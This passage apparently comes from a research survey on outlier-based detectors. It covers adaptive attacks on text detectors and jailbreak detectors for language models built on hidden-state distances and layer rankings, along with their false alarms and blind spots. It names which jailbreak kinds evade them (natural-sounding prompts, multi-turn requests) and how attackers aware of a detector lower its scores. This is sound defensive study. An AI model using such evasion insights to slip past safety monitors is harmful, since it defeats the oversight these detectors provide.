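Most of the improvement over the ordinary Gaussian comes from reducing the number of features. All the detectors did poorly on the short reviews, whose median length is 16 words, compared with 161 for the long ones. With a threshold that falsely flags 10% of normal texts, the full detector caught 96.6% of the altered long reviews but only 66.1% of the short ones.

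When the attacker knew the general method and kept replacing words after the classifier's answer had changed, the AUROC on long reviews fell by about 3 to 6 points. An attacker with full access to the detector could evade it, as with images, but the resulting texts had more grammatical errors and strayed further from the original meaning. Evasion is therefore harder than with photographs if a person or a second detector reads the text.

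### Jailbreaks as outliers

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model answer a request it would normally refuse. A detector can check the model's hidden states for signs of a jailbreak before the model writes anything. One such detector, JBShield, failed against attackers who took it into account. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) rebuilt the defence around the Mahalanobis distance and tested it on Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers.

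Their detector uses the model's "refusal direction", which is the difference between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts at a given layer. For a new prompt, it does the following:

1. At layers 18, 25 and 32, it computes the cosine of the angle between the refusal direction and the hidden state of each of the last five tokens. This gives 15 numbers.
2. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from these 15 numbers to the mean for harmless prompts and to the mean for openly harmful ones, each with its own covariance.
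3. It rejects the prompt if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold that 95% of the calibration prompts stay below.

Calibration uses 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, but no jailbreaks. The detector then looks for prompts that resemble neither group. It accepts openly harmful prompts as normal, presumably because the language model usually refuses them. A covariance matrix of 15 features estimated from 100 prompts can be inverted but may be unreliable, so Derya and Sunar applied Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.

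At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector caught all 164 jailbreaks of the kind that had defeated JBShield. At a 1% rate, it caught 133 (81.1%). Derya and Sunar designed the detector after studying how such prompts affect the hidden states, so these results are weak evidence of how well it catches unknown attacks. Nine other kinds of jailbreak provide a better test. At the 5% rate, the detector caught every example of five of these kinds, but only 72% and 58% of two kinds that read like natural text. JBShield caught 97% and 77% of those two, although it needed examples of each kind for calibration.

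*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that does not require estimating a covariance. At every layer, it sorts 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts by distance from the new prompt and records how high the nearest harmless ones rank. A harmless prompt should have harmless neighbours at every layer, while a jailbreak tends to be close to harmful prompts at some layers and to harmless ones at others. A general-purpose outlier detector, fitted only to the rankings of harmless prompts, then classifies the new prompt from its rankings across all layers. On Llama-2-7B, the method caught 95% of jailbreaks from one standard attack and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary prompts.

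### Unusual prompts and harmful prompts

Rejecting outliers protects a model only to the extent that harmful prompts are unusual and harmless ones are not. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust The Typical*, arguing that safety should come from understanding what is safe rather than from listing threats. Their detector learns only from safe prompts and treats any large deviation as a possible threat. They report the best results so far on 18 benchmarks, with up to 40 times fewer false alarms than specialised safety models. The benchmarks include jailbreaks, hate speech and harmless prompts that safety systems tend to refuse.

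The approach can fail when harmless prompts come from a new source. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) re-tests JailDAM, a detector that learns only from harmless inputs to models that read both images and text. When the test included unfamiliar harmless inputs, such as questions about medical scans, JailDAM's AUROC fell from 91.3% to 70.6%. On the original, easier test, a plain Mahalanobis distance to harmless inputs reached 99.4%. A near-perfect score on a test with one harmless dataset may therefore mean only that the detector recognises that dataset.

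*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a detector that avoids this failure, although it too was trained only on safe inputs. Its scores for difficult exam questions on unrelated topics were about the same as its scores for familiar harmless inputs. Adding harmful examples to its training did not consistently improve it. The outcome probably depends on whether the features reflect a prompt's topic or its purpose.

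Detectors are particularly prone to false alarms on harmless prompts that contain sensitive words, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. Zhang and colleagues set several detectors to wrongly flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, then tested them on harmless prompts with sensitive words. Seven existing detectors wrongly flagged between 3% and 55% of these prompts, while Zhang and colleagues' own detector flagged 2%. Their detector had an advantage because a quarter of its harmless reference prompts were of this type. Adding such prompts to the other detectors' training data reduced their false alarms, but most of them then caught fewer jailbreaks.

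A detector can also model harmful inputs directly. The contrastive method in the paper that re-tests JailDAM fits Gaussians to several sets of harmless and malicious inputs, again with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, and scores a new input by

$$S(x) = \min_{\text{harmless}} \sqrt{D(x)} - \min_{\text{malicious}} \sqrt{D(x)}$$

where $D$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to each set. An input far from everything no longer gets a high score just for being far away. With the LLaVA model, the AUROC was 98.6% on a varied test that included a type of attack missing from the training data. The detector caught 97.2% of malicious inputs but also rejected 15.2% of harmless ones. That would be too many for most services, although a stricter threshold would lower it at some cost in detection.

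*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) fits one Gaussian to safe prompts and another to unsafe prompts, with a shared covariance, and flags a prompt far from both as unfamiliar rather than unsafe. Derya and Sunar use nearly the same calculation but interpret a large distance from both groups as evidence of an attack. The distance alone is not enough to determine whether such a prompt is an attack or just unfamiliar.

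Harmful texts can also score as more normal than harmless ones. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) described each text by nine features that summarise how a small language model's hidden states change between layers, and fitted a Mahalanobis distance to harmless texts. On hateful tweets the AUROC was 44.4%, so a hateful tweet scored as more normal than a harmless one more often than not. A linear classifier trained with labels reached 64.4% on the same features, so they did contain some information about hatefulness.

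The reversal comes from how tightly the hateful texts cluster. If a group of texts has mean $\nu$ and covariance $C$, its average squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = (\nu-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\nu-\mu) + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}C)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ describe the harmless texts. For the harmless texts themselves, the first term is 0 and the second is 9, one for each feature. Suppose the hateful texts have a mean at a squared distance of 1 but only half the variance in every direction. Their average is then 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, which makes them look more normal even though their centre is further away. Low variance helps house numbers get high likelihood from an image model in much the same way.

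The reversal is fairly small and does not occur for every kind of text. Spam and the jailbreaks in the development data scored as unusual, as intended, but the result on held-out jailbreaks was inconclusive. Ironic tweets also scored as more normal than other tweets, with an AUROC of 43.5%, so the reversal is not specific to harmful content.

Saghir also found that text length can make a detector look better than it is. One earlier score, adapted to prompts, had an AUROC of 91.9% on spam and 83.6% on jailbreaks. When Saghir compared only texts of similar length, these figures fell to 53.0% and 45.5%. Matching by length discarded many texts, which may account for part of the drop, but much of the score's apparent performance seems to have come from length.

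Some jailbreaks spread a harmful goal over a conversation in which each request looks harmless. The contrastive detector missed these when its training data included other malicious inputs but none of this kind. Adding five to ten examples greatly improved detection.
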